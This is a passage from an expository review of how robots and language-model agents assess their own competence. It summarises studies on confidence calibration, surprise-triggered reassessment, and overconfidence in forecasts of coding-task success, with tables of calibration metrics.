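Robot B scores much higher although it is half as likely to be on time. That ranking may suit a customer who values every minute saved and doesn't mind a short delay, but one who has to catch a train should choose A.

### Why the score is not a probability

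Israelsen and colleagues say that self-confidence is generally not the same as the probability of success, and they give two reasons. The first is that a robot may have a high probability of success and yet barely meet the standard each time, whereas engineers prefer a structure that can bear far more than its expected load. The second is that a probability can come from a good model and a good solver or from poor ones, and a supervisor would want to know which.

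Both concerns are sound, but the outcome score doesn't fully address the first. Suppose a third robot arrives after 29 minutes in every simulated run. Its shortfall is zero, so its score is 1, the same as for a robot that always arrives after five minutes. If real journeys take 5% longer than simulated ones, the 29-minute robot will always be late. Israelsen and colleagues interpret a score of 1 as certainty that the robot will vastly exceed the standard, but their own examples show that the size of the surplus doesn't affect the score once no simulated run falls short. They mention computing the score for several standards as one remedy. With a limit of 25 minutes instead of 30, the 29-minute robot would score −1, and the customer would see how small its margin was.

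The second concern is a reason to report more than one number, which can include the probability of success. In work that preceded the full framework, Sweet and colleagues, and Kuter and Miller, combined this probability with a measure of how sensitive it is to uncertain data. A robot could then report an 80% chance of arriving on time that would fall to 50% if traffic were a little heavier than expected.

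Calibration of the outcome score is easiest to define for a simpler version that ignores the size of each margin and uses only the odds of meeting the standard. With $k = 1$, that score equals $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the probability of success, so A's 80% becomes 0.6. Anyone can convert the score back into a probability and check it against results in the usual way. Israelsen and colleagues cite several studies that scored outcome assessments with the Brier score.

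The version with margins needs a different test, one that compares the predicted surplus and shortfall with those on real deliveries. A's score is accurate if its real trips also average four minutes of surplus and four of shortfall. If we instead rescaled A's score of 0 to a probability of 50% and compared it with the 80% of deliveries that arrive on time, A would look underconfident by 30 points even if the simulation were perfect.

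One could also tabulate past success rates for each score, as in recalibration, but the score leaves out information that the table would need. For example, robot A and a robot that is equally likely to be five minutes early or late both score 0. Someone who needs the probability should therefore ask for it directly, which requires no extra simulations.

Other methods estimate this probability without FaMSeC. In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues have the robot check whether the assumptions behind its design hold, such as that its sensors work properly. A follow-up, *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023), adds a check on whether the resulting prediction of success or failure is correct. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot may rest on so many assumptions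 that its designers can't list them all. Their own approach instead tests the combined consequences of those assumptions, but only the consequences that appear in its simulations or records.

*A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Competency Self-Assessments in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir) sorts methods by where the self-assessment comes from. Test-based methods compare predictions with observations or standards, as FaMSeC mostly does. Learning-based methods train a model of the machine's competence on its experience. Knowledge-based methods reason from facts that experts have written down, such as the conditions a robot needs for each step of a task. Statistical tests need something to predict, learning needs experience that includes failures, and experts have to write down new facts for new kinds of task.

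### Reassessment during a mission

A robot's forecast of its own performance, made before departure, can go out of date when debris blocks a road or a wheel starts to slip. The robot could rerun the simulations behind the forecast every second, but that may take more computing power than it has. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, propose rerunning them only when something unexpected happens.

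Before the mission, the robot simulates the task and stores the distribution of states it expects at each moment. During the mission, it compares each observation with the stored prediction using a "surprise index", the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. Suppose the model gives a 70% chance of seeing no craters, 20% of seeing one, 8% of seeing two and 2% of seeing three. If the robot sees one crater, the index is 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. If it sees two, the index is 0.02. Conlon and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05, so after seeing two craters the robot would run new simulations from its current position and then report its confidence again.

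Conlon and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to one of three places on a grid with craters and dust. The robot chose the destination with the highest confidence. When the obstacles stayed still, reassessing confidence was no better than assessing it once at the start. When the obstacles moved after ten steps without the robot's knowledge, the robot that reassessed made significantly more deliveries than one that assessed itself once. In another test, the robot's confidence fell when obstacles appeared and rose when they disappeared. These results show that the confidence reports changed in the right direction and helped the robot choose. However, the study did not compare stated confidence with success rates, so it doesn't show that the reports were calibrated.

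A later study, Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, tested the method on a real wheeled robot in a laboratory. The robot used a detailed simulator as its model and reported its confidence that it would reach the goal within 60 seconds of driving. Sandbags on the route produced much more surprise when the model left them out than when it included them. The surprise index therefore measures how wrong the model is, and even a very difficult route can produce no surprise if the model represents it accurately.

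Checking for surprise took about 0.003 seconds, while a full reassessment took about 46 seconds. In simulation, a more sensitive trigger used more computing time but brought the robot's reports closer to what it would have reported if it had repeated its simulations at every step. If the simulator is wrong, both sets of reports can be wrong. Each assessment used only ten simulated runs, so a robot with a 10% risk of failure in its own model would see no failures about 35% of the time and report full confidence.

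The threshold must be chosen carefully even when the model is right. If a robot checks three independent measurements every second with a threshold of 0.05, chance alone will trigger about nine reassessments a minute. In the simulations, the researchers set a minimum spread of one metre on predicted positions to keep the model from being too precise. This also suppresses false alarms, but at a threshold of 0.05 the robot must then be about two metres from its expected position to trigger a reassessment. The researchers suggest a sensitive trigger for a Mars rover and a less sensitive one for a food-delivery robot, which would otherwise keep stopping to reassess itself.

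In ten demonstration runs, the researchers put a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, ran its simulations and reported "very bad confidence". A supervisor steered it around the box and handed control back. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route. The supervisor was the study's first author, so the demonstration shows only that the system can work. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), an earlier experiment with other participants, found that people usually gave the robot less control after poor reports, though some still left it on automatic.

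### Automated driving

An automated car has little time to reassess itself, and its driver may be looking at something else. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, therefore requires the car to ask the driver to take over by issuing a "transition demand". For a planned event, such as the end of the motorway, the car must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, it must do so as soon as it detects the event. If the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop, normally at least ten seconds after the demand.

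The planned case hardly needs a confidence report, because the car can calculate from a map and its speed when it will leave its permitted conditions. The unplanned case depends on how early the car detects the problem. At 130 kilometres per hour, the car travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, so if its sensors detect a hazard 200 metres ahead, the driver has less than six seconds.

Predicting failures from driving data could give more warning, since the car might recognise a pattern that preceded earlier failures. But Conlon and colleagues point out that such methods need examples of both competent and incompetent behaviour, and examples of incompetent behaviour may be hard or impossible to collect. For instance, a car has fewer failures to learn from as its driving improves.

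### When the model is wrong

All the FaMSeC calculations rely on an explicit model that predicts the result of each action. A language-model agent that repairs software usually has no such model, so it can't simulate a thousand repairs with little computation before it starts. It could attempt the repair many times in an isolated copy of the repository, much as Kadavath and colleagues had a language model answer each question 30 times, but every attempt would take as much computation as the real job. A predictive model can be learned instead of written by hand. Several of the studies that Israelsen and colleagues cite use neural networks that learn to predict the results of a robot's actions.

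A model helps only as far as it is accurate. In the grid experiment, the robot's model had the same rules of movement as the simulated world and could be wrong only about where the obstacles were. A real robot's model can also be wrong about how the robot will move. Suppose a delivery robot's model gives a 2% risk of getting stuck on a footbridge, when the real risk is 20%. The robot will report 98% confidence in crossing. It may observe nothing surprising on the way to the bridge, in which case the surprise index can reveal the mistake only after the robot gets stuck.

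The index covers only the quantities that designers chose to monitor, so it misses some errors. Israelsen and colleagues concede that an agent can at best detect "whatever it is designed to look for". For example, a robot that monitors its position but not its cargo could deliver a crushed parcel without registering any surprise.

After detecting a surprise, the robot must also correct its model. In the laboratory, its camera identified obstacles by the coded markers on them. Outside the laboratory, a concrete block and a cardboard box may look the same size to a sensor, although the robot could drive over only the box. If it mistakes the block for a box, its new simulations will show a clear route and its confidence will rise just before it hits the block. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could supply the missing information.

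## Does a language model's stated confidence track the correctness of its answers?

Researchers have to get a confidence figure from the language model itself, because it has no simulator in which to count failures. They can look at the probabilities it assigns to words, ask it for a number, compare its answers over repeated attempts, or examine its internal activity. These methods measure different things and can give different confidence figures for the same answer.

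### Four ways to read out confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can take the probability of the token "C" as the model's confidence in answer C. This takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the probabilities, which companies often don't provide. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, tested 19 language models through online services, and none of the services returned usable token probabilities.

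A token probability measures how likely a word is to come next, which may differ from the chance that the answer is right. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might give 60% to "Canberra" and 35% to "The", as the start of "The capital is Canberra". The 60% would understate the model's confidence, because both replies name the same city. Token probabilities can also overstate confidence when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written that the answer should be C, the token "C" is almost certain to follow, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence. On the three models with both measures, the stated figures were usually lower and slightly better calibrated.

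Verbalized confidence is the number a model gives when someone asks how confident it is. This method works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the reply, so most of the 2026 studies use it. Its weakness is that the number is itself generated text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often its own answers are right when it expresses confidence. Training on human ratings could make this worse if people prefer answers that sound sure. But a developer can also train a model to report figures that match its results, so the paper's argument can't settle how accurate the figures are without measurement.

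Researchers can also ask a model the same question ten times, with some randomness in the output, and use the frequency of the most common answer as a measure of confidence. This requires no access to the model's internals, but they must generate ten answers instead of one and, with free text, decide which answers mean the same thing. Agreement measures only consistency, so a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia nine times out of ten looks 90% confident in a wrong answer. Kadavath and colleagues, by contrast, knew the right answers, so their repeated samples measured how often the model was correct.

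The fourth method uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a question. Researchers record the activations for many questions, mark which questions the model answered correctly, and train a classifier to predict correctness from the activations. This requires full access to the model and a large set of marked answers. Kadavath and colleagues trained a predictor of this kind in 2022 by adding an extra output to the model. It worked partly on new kinds of question, but was less well calibrated on them. The classifier may also learn which topics were easy in its training set. If the model did well on geography questions in that set, the classifier may assign high confidence to any geography question, including much harder ones.

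### The 2026 evidence on stated confidence

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, kept private so that no model could have seen them in training. A quarter of the questions were about physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter were calculations, and another set asked for a particular word in a well-known book. The rest were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The prompt defined a confidence of 100 as certainty and 25 as a random guess among the four options. Each model answered the full set three times.

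I calculated the last column of the table myself. It gives the Brier score each participant would have had if it had stated its average accuracy as its confidence on every question, easy or hard.

| Participant | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
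| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. By their main measure, the Brier score, this rests on a tie that Claude Opus 4.6 wins only before rounding, and the difference is far smaller than the variation between runs. The last column is better evidence. Opus 4.6 cut its score by 43% compared with constant confidence, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview by 28%. Gemini reached 0.103 largely by being right more often, while Opus relied more on knowing which answers were doubtful. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by writing "69%" every time.

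Accuracy also doesn't reliably predict calibration among the other models. GPT-5 with low reasoning effort was right about as often as Claude Opus 4.5 (74.9% against 74.5%), but its ECE was 0.078, little more than half of Opus 4.5's. Some of the error was underconfidence. On the unknowable questions, strong models tended to report 25% confidence but were right far more often, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others.

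Ibrahim and Zaki studied newer models on a more practical job, labelling text for social scientists. The models decided, for example, whether a message was polite, which emotion it expressed or which political side its author was on. The main comparison covers 15 such tasks, with up to 500 items each. The researchers took their prompts from an earlier study and added a line asking the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Each figure below is the median over the 15 tasks.

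| Model | ECE | Share of items given at least 90% | Accuracy on those items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.075 | 10% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.189 | 74% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.233 | 71% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The Claude models reported high confidence on only a minority of items, while GPT-5.6 Sol reported at least 90% confidence on about three quarters of items and was wrong on roughly one in four of those. Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at identifying which labels to keep than its ECE suggests. If a researcher starts with a model's most confident labels and gradually adds less confident ones, the average accuracy of the kept labels over that process is slightly higher for Gemini (0.801) than for Opus 5 (0.783).

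Ibrahim and Zaki expected all 19 language models to be worse calibrated than Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each label instead of free text. Jev's median expected calibration error (ECE) across tasks was 0.157, which was lower, and so better, than that of 16 of the models but not the three newest Claude models. They conclude that the old rule that language models can't state trustworthy confidence in words no longer holds for all models. Jev did much worse than its median on the task of judging empathy in peer support conversations, where it assigned a probability of at least 90% to its answer on 78% of the items but was right on only 38% of those.

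### Why the results disagree

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an ECE of 0.086 on ConfidenceBench and 0.233 in the annotation study. Part of the difference probably comes from what counts as correct. A calculation has one right answer, but a politeness label records a human judgement on which trained annotators often disagree. A model can therefore give a sensible label that differs from the official one. To be calibrated, it has to estimate the chance that its label matches the annotators' label. If it instead reports how sure it is of its own reading, it will look overconfident.

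Ibrahim and Zaki also ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at low reasoning effort, which may have put them at a disadvantage to the Claude models. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5's ECE on ConfidenceBench was only 0.011 higher at low effort than at the standard setting, though newer models may respond differently.

How well calibrated a model looks also depends on whose answer it is judging. In one test by Michael and colleagues, the researchers supplied an answer, told the model it was the model's own, and asked how likely it was to be correct. About 52% of the answers were correct. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence in them was 96%, and OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%. On a set of science questions that the models answered themselves, Sonnet 4 was right 97% of the time with an average confidence of 92%, while o3 was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 83%.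 o3 therefore looks much better calibrated than Sonnet 4 on the first test but worse on the second.

Researchers differ in how they treat missing answers. ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted a refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which is calibrated by construction. GPT-5 Nano refused 19% of the time, so this rule probably made it look better calibrated than it was. Ibrahim and Zaki computed calibration only on items with a usable confidence figure, which excluded more than half of the items for DeepSeek V3.2. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which cut their set of logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test from 230 to 86. If the discarded puzzles were the harder ones, the models look better than they should.

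ECE also depends on how the reports are grouped. In the annotation study, switching from groups that covered equal ranges of confidence to groups with equal numbers of items narrowed the lead of the newest Claude models. Sonnet 5 fell slightly behind Jev, while Opus 5 stayed ahead.

Some studies ask models to rate their confidence on a scale instead of giving a probability. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, removed a stretch of steps from each of 200 formal proofs and asked models to fill the gap or declare that nothing could fill it. The researchers first asked for confidence between 0 and 1, but switched to a scale from 1 to 5 because the models used only a handful of values. An expected calibration error (ECE) computed from such a scale depends on the probability that researchers assign to each rating.

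Models behaved very differently when they failed at these proofs. DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 each wrongly declared more than 150 gaps impossible to fill, with a median confidence of 4, though they often wrote that they had given up because the problem was too complex. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro also declared a gap impossible to fill but reported low confidence because it might have missed a solution. Even so, Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that every model was overconfident and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the worst calibrated of the strong models.

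Rounding explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Michael and colleagues found that on one question set, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, compared with 61% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But rounding to the nearest 5% moves a figure by at most 2.5 points and adds at most about 0.0006 to the expected Brier score of a calibrated model. Claude Sonnet 3.7 rounded 90% of its figures on that set and still had an ECE of 0.040. Rounding matters more for someone who needs 99% reliability, because 98% and 99.9% both round to 100%.

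### Hard questions

Difficulty has a larger effect. To measure it, Michael and colleagues needed questions that differ in difficulty and in nothing else, so they built a test called LifeEval. A model learns that, for example, an American man has lived to at least 25. It guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For a guess of $k$ years and a margin of $r$ years, the true probability comes from official life tables:

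$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i \, q_i,$$

where $S_i$ is the chance that he survives to age $i$, given the age he has already reached, and $q_i$ is the chance that someone of that age and sex dies before the next birthday. The researchers can therefore compare each stated confidence with a known probability, instead of with a single outcome that may owe a lot to luck.

Across all 11 models, which date from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 34.2% with a one-year margin, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a 20-year margin, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between the two margins, but stated confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, since the 1970s. If confidence responds too weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and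 may be too low on easy ones.

The two errors can cancel out. In a test with two 20-year questions for every one-year question, the models' mean confidence would be 65.1% and their mean probability of being right 64.5%. They would look almost free of overconfidence, although they overstate their chances by 25 points on a third of the questions. An ECE would still reveal the problem in this case, because the models give the hard questions lower confidence, which puts those questions in a different group.

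Even the ECE can look good when hard and easy questions receive similar confidence, as with reporter A in the invented example. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reported an average confidence of 81% on 86 law-school puzzles and got 42% of them right. On 173 reading questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, it reported 84% and got 98% right. If every report had been close to these averages, all 259 would have fallen into one group with a mean confidence of 83% and a success rate of 79%, giving an ECE of 0.04. To a user who needed four correct answers out of five, the agent would have seemed roughly at its limit of competence, when it was far beyond that limit on the puzzles and well within it on the reading questions.

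Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to the LifeEval margins much better than the other models did. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six. Michael and colleagues also measured how quickly overconfidence rises with difficulty, on a scale where a model that ignored difficulty completely would score about 1 and a model that adjusted fully would score 0. Claude Haiku 3 scored 0.996. The chat models averaged 0.73 and the reasoning models averaged 0.17, so the reasoning models still became somewhat more overconfident as difficulty increased.

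I would not expect a correlation of 0.94 on most other tasks. A correlation, like the AUROC, would stay the same if a model halved all its reports, so a high one doesn't prove calibration. LifeEval also puts the difficulty in plain view, since anyone can see that a one-year margin is harder to hit than a 20-year margin. A bug report rarely shows how hard the bug will be to fix. Some models may have memorised the life tables, too. A language model used as a judge found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It found almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, whose ECEs on LifeEval were still only 0.040 and 0.063, so memory can't explain the whole advantage. (The judge was Sonnet 4 itself.)

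A model can also look well calibrated because a test is easy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9% and was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8% and was right 84.3% of the time. On a harder test, the models had to find and combine facts from a folder of financial documents. Sol's accuracy was 82.9% even when the folder held only relevant documents, so if its confidence had stayed at 97.9%, it would have been overconfident by 15 points. Sánchez reports that models state the same confidence whether they are right or wrong. Both tests are small, with 34 and 41 distinct questions, and the author works for a company in the field.

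Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. They later excluded 13 because a solution already existed or the statement was faulty. The model worked on the conjectures for about three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. On the remaining 87, its mean confidence was 62%, and it solved nine (10%). The ECE was 0.51. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

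The forecasts were still useful for ranking the problems. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and 5 of the other 70. The AUROC was 0.71, though that figure is uncertain because the model solved only nine problems.

The way the model chose the problems probably made the overconfidence worse. Suppose its estimates over all open conjectures are right on average, but many are far too high or far too low. The conjectures it rates above 50% will then include many that it has overrated and leave out many that it has underrated. Calibrated estimates would stay calibrated under this selection, because a 60% rating would still mean a 60% chance. People make the same kind of selection when they give an agent only the tasks it reports it can do.

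## Do language-model agents know when they will fail at a long task?

In the experiments published so far, language-model agents mostly do not know when they will fail at a long task. On software tasks, they often overestimate their chances of success by 20 percentage points or more, and their confidence reports distinguish successes from failures only slightly better than chance. The fullest evidence comes from two studies. In December 2025, Barkan and colleagues tested Llama, GPT and Claude models before and during their work, and examined how the models' forecasts affected their decisions. In February 2026, Kaddour and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 before, during and after longer repairs.

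### Forecasts before the work

Barkan and colleagues began with 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench test set. They told each model not to solve the problem yet, warned that failing after predicting success would be "a very costly mistake", and asked for its chance of success as a percentage. The model then wrote the code in a separate conversation. Despite the warning, every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance.

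Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to improve too. The GPT and Llama models showed neither trend, yet several of them had a higher AUROC than most of the Claude models.

Kaddour and colleagues studied forecasts on tasks longer than writing a short Python function, which takes only one step. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of repairs to real software projects. A typical repair changes about 107 lines in four files, and an agent may work on it for a quarter of an hour. GPT-5.2-Codex completed 35% of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 27% and Gemini 3 Pro 22%. Before each attempt, a separate assessor forecast the outcome without running any code, because trying out a fix might have led it to judge that fix instead of the task.

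The average forecasts were 70% for GPT, 64% for Claude and 99% for Gemini. An average of 99% leaves almost no room to distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Asking all three models didn't help much. Their forecasts fell on the same side of 50% for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### When failure costs money

An overconfident forecast does harm when someone acts on it. Barkan and colleagues tested whether models act on their own forecasts and whether they become more cautious after failing. They offered each model nine of the one-dollar contracts from the example of the three reporters, one at a time. For each offer, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. It could still see its earlier offers, code and results.

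The researchers wanted every model to face even odds. They kept 271 BigCodeBench tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, and left out the rest. Nine contracts can combine solvable and unsolvable tasks in $2^9 = 512$ different orders, and each model went through all 512. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, the researchers replaced the tasks that no longer fitted.)

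If $a_s$ is the share of solvable tasks that a model accepts and $a_u$ the share of unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(a_s - a_u).$$

A model earns nothing on average if it accepts every task or declines every task. With perfect foresight, it would earn 50 cents per offer. Declining more tasks raises its earnings only if it turns down more unsolvable tasks than solvable ones.

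GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end of a sequence as at the start, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 cut its acceptance rate to about half by the fifth contract, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it would fail. It had begun to act on its existing ranking of the tasks, much as someone who follows reporter C might learn to turn down tasks rated "80%". The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. All the models remained overconfident to some degree, and each one's average stated confidence was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

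Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational, given their inflated estimates. For each level of accumulated profit $w$, they looked for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and this threshold accounted for nearly all the decisions. They then worked out how much each model would have to value money to behave this way. At the threshold $p$ a rational agent is indifferent, so

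$$p\,[u(w+1)-u(w)] = (1-p)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)],$$

where $u(w)$ is the value that the agent places on having $w$ dollars. With a threshold of 75%, losing a dollar must matter three times as much as gaining one. By this measure all the models were averse to risk.

The evidence that the models decided rationally is weaker than it sounds. The researchers check that $u$ rises with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any threshold between 0 and 100%. A model that accepts almost every contract also passes the threshold test easily, because a threshold of zero describes its decisions well. Models may also have appeared risk-averse partly because the prompt told them to decline any contract on which they were "not confident". The experiment does show that stated confidence and decisions were correlated, but each reply gave the confidence figure first, so a model may have chosen its decision to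 match the figure it had just written.

The even odds also make the task artificial. The researchers removed 676 tasks that some models could solve and others couldn't, many of which were probably near a model's limit of competence. An agent choosing among ordinary tasks would encounter more tasks like these.

### Reports during the work

An agent can revise its forecast as it works through a long task. Barkan and colleagues tested this on 499 repairs from SWE-bench Verified, which is similar to SWE-bench Pro but easier. They ran ten versions of OpenAI and Claude models, counting different reasoning settings separately, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. They told the agent in the prompt that they were judging the accuracy of its estimates, not its success at the repairs.

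All ten models were overconfident. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose in the early steps and then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would complete, which widened the gap between those tasks and the ones they would fail, but it kept rising slowly on the latter, which narrowed the gap again. Several Sonnet models recovered some ability to tell successes from failures when the researchers asked them to review their work after submitting it. Models that reasoned at length did no better than the others.

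Kaddour and colleagues found a drift in the opposite direction. The table gives the average confidence at each stage.

| Model | Base rate | Before | 25% of steps | 50% | 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

These averages change far too much to pass the consistency test. Claude's average fell to 17%, then rose to 61% once there was a finished patch to read.

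The agents' falling confidence was a poor predictor of which repairs would fail. At each checkpoint, average confidence on successful and failed runs differed by at most five points. Claude's confidence fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). That difference is small enough to be luck, but it is no evidence that Claude could tell which runs would fail. Gemini may be an exception, because its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but with only 22 successes, a 95% interval around 0.64 would run from roughly 0.50 to 0.78.

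Calibration can also be misleading on its own. Between the first checkpoint and the second, Claude's ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19, while its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52. Its reports came closer to the base rate on average but became less useful for deciding which runs to stop.

Confidence rose in one study and fell in the other, but the studies differ in too many ways to say for sure why. In Barkan's experiment, the working agent judged itself with its earlier estimates still in view, and it was told in its prompt that 70 tool calls were more than enough. In Kaddour's, a fresh assessor read another agent's unfinished work with instructions to look for signs of confusion, which would tend to lower its confidence. Kaddour's tasks were also harder, and the models were mostly different.

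Self-assessment doesn't always raise confidence, however. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, had five open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) answer difficult questions by searching the web, and asked each agent for its confidence at every step. Average confidence fell from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, but the agents succeeded on only 31% of these runs. Whether confidence rises or falls seems to depend on the model, the task and the wording of the question, and neither change reliably predicts how a run will end.

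Researchers can find the halfway point of a run only after it has finished. Someone watching a live agent doesn't know whether its twentieth step is near the beginning or the end, so the mid-task results in the studies by Kaddour and Li depend on information that a real monitor would lack.

### Reports on finished work

Kaddour's assessors were far too confident about finished patches, by 55 points for Gemini, and were poor at telling good patches from bad ones, even though a finished patch should be easier to judge than a plan. The table gives the AUROC, with 95% intervals where Kaddour and colleagues report them. In the last column, the assessor was told to look for bugs.

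| Model | Before the work | After, ordinary review | After, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43 to 0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.76) |

All three models scored slightly higher when assessing tasks before the work than in an ordinary review afterwards, although the later assessor had more information. None of these differences is statistically significant, and a hundred tasks are too few to be conclusive. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the assessor from the difficulty of the task. In one case, a repair to a web browser depended on the exact name of an internal setting. The assessor that saw only the task gave the repair a 45% chance of success, because the agent would probably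 get the name wrong. The assessor that saw the patch judged the code sound and gave it 82%, but the patch failed.

Models might be overconfident because they favour their own work, so the researchers checked for this on 25 tasks. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. Both models were overconfident about each other's patches as well as their own, so favouritism can't be the main cause.

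In the bug-finding review, the reviewer looked for ways a patch might fail instead of confirming that it worked. One task was to make searches of a book catalogue return a certain identifier, and the patch added that identifier to the list of fields to fetch. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further, correctly noticed that a later function would still drop the field, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

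Across all tasks, this instruction lowered the average reported confidence to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. A review also cost 52 cents instead of 23.

### Lower confidence or better judgement?

A reviewer's ECE can fall without the reviewer getting better at telling working patches from broken ones. Suppose a reviewer gives patches a 73% chance of working on average, but only 35% of them work. Subtracting 30 points from every report lowers the average to 43%, which is much closer to the truth, and will usually lower the ECE. But the AUROC stays the same, because the subtraction adds no information about any particular patch. If 90% of the patches had worked, the same subtraction would have made calibration worse.

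To find out which had happened, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in confidence on working and failing patches. GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failing ones, so looking for bugs lowered its confidence without making it much better at telling the two apart. Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failing ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18, which suggests that these two models did find real faults. With so few successes, though, neither difference is statistically significant.

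For GPT, a simple statistical correction worked better than the more expensive review. Platt scaling takes a raw score $s$ and converts it into a probability,

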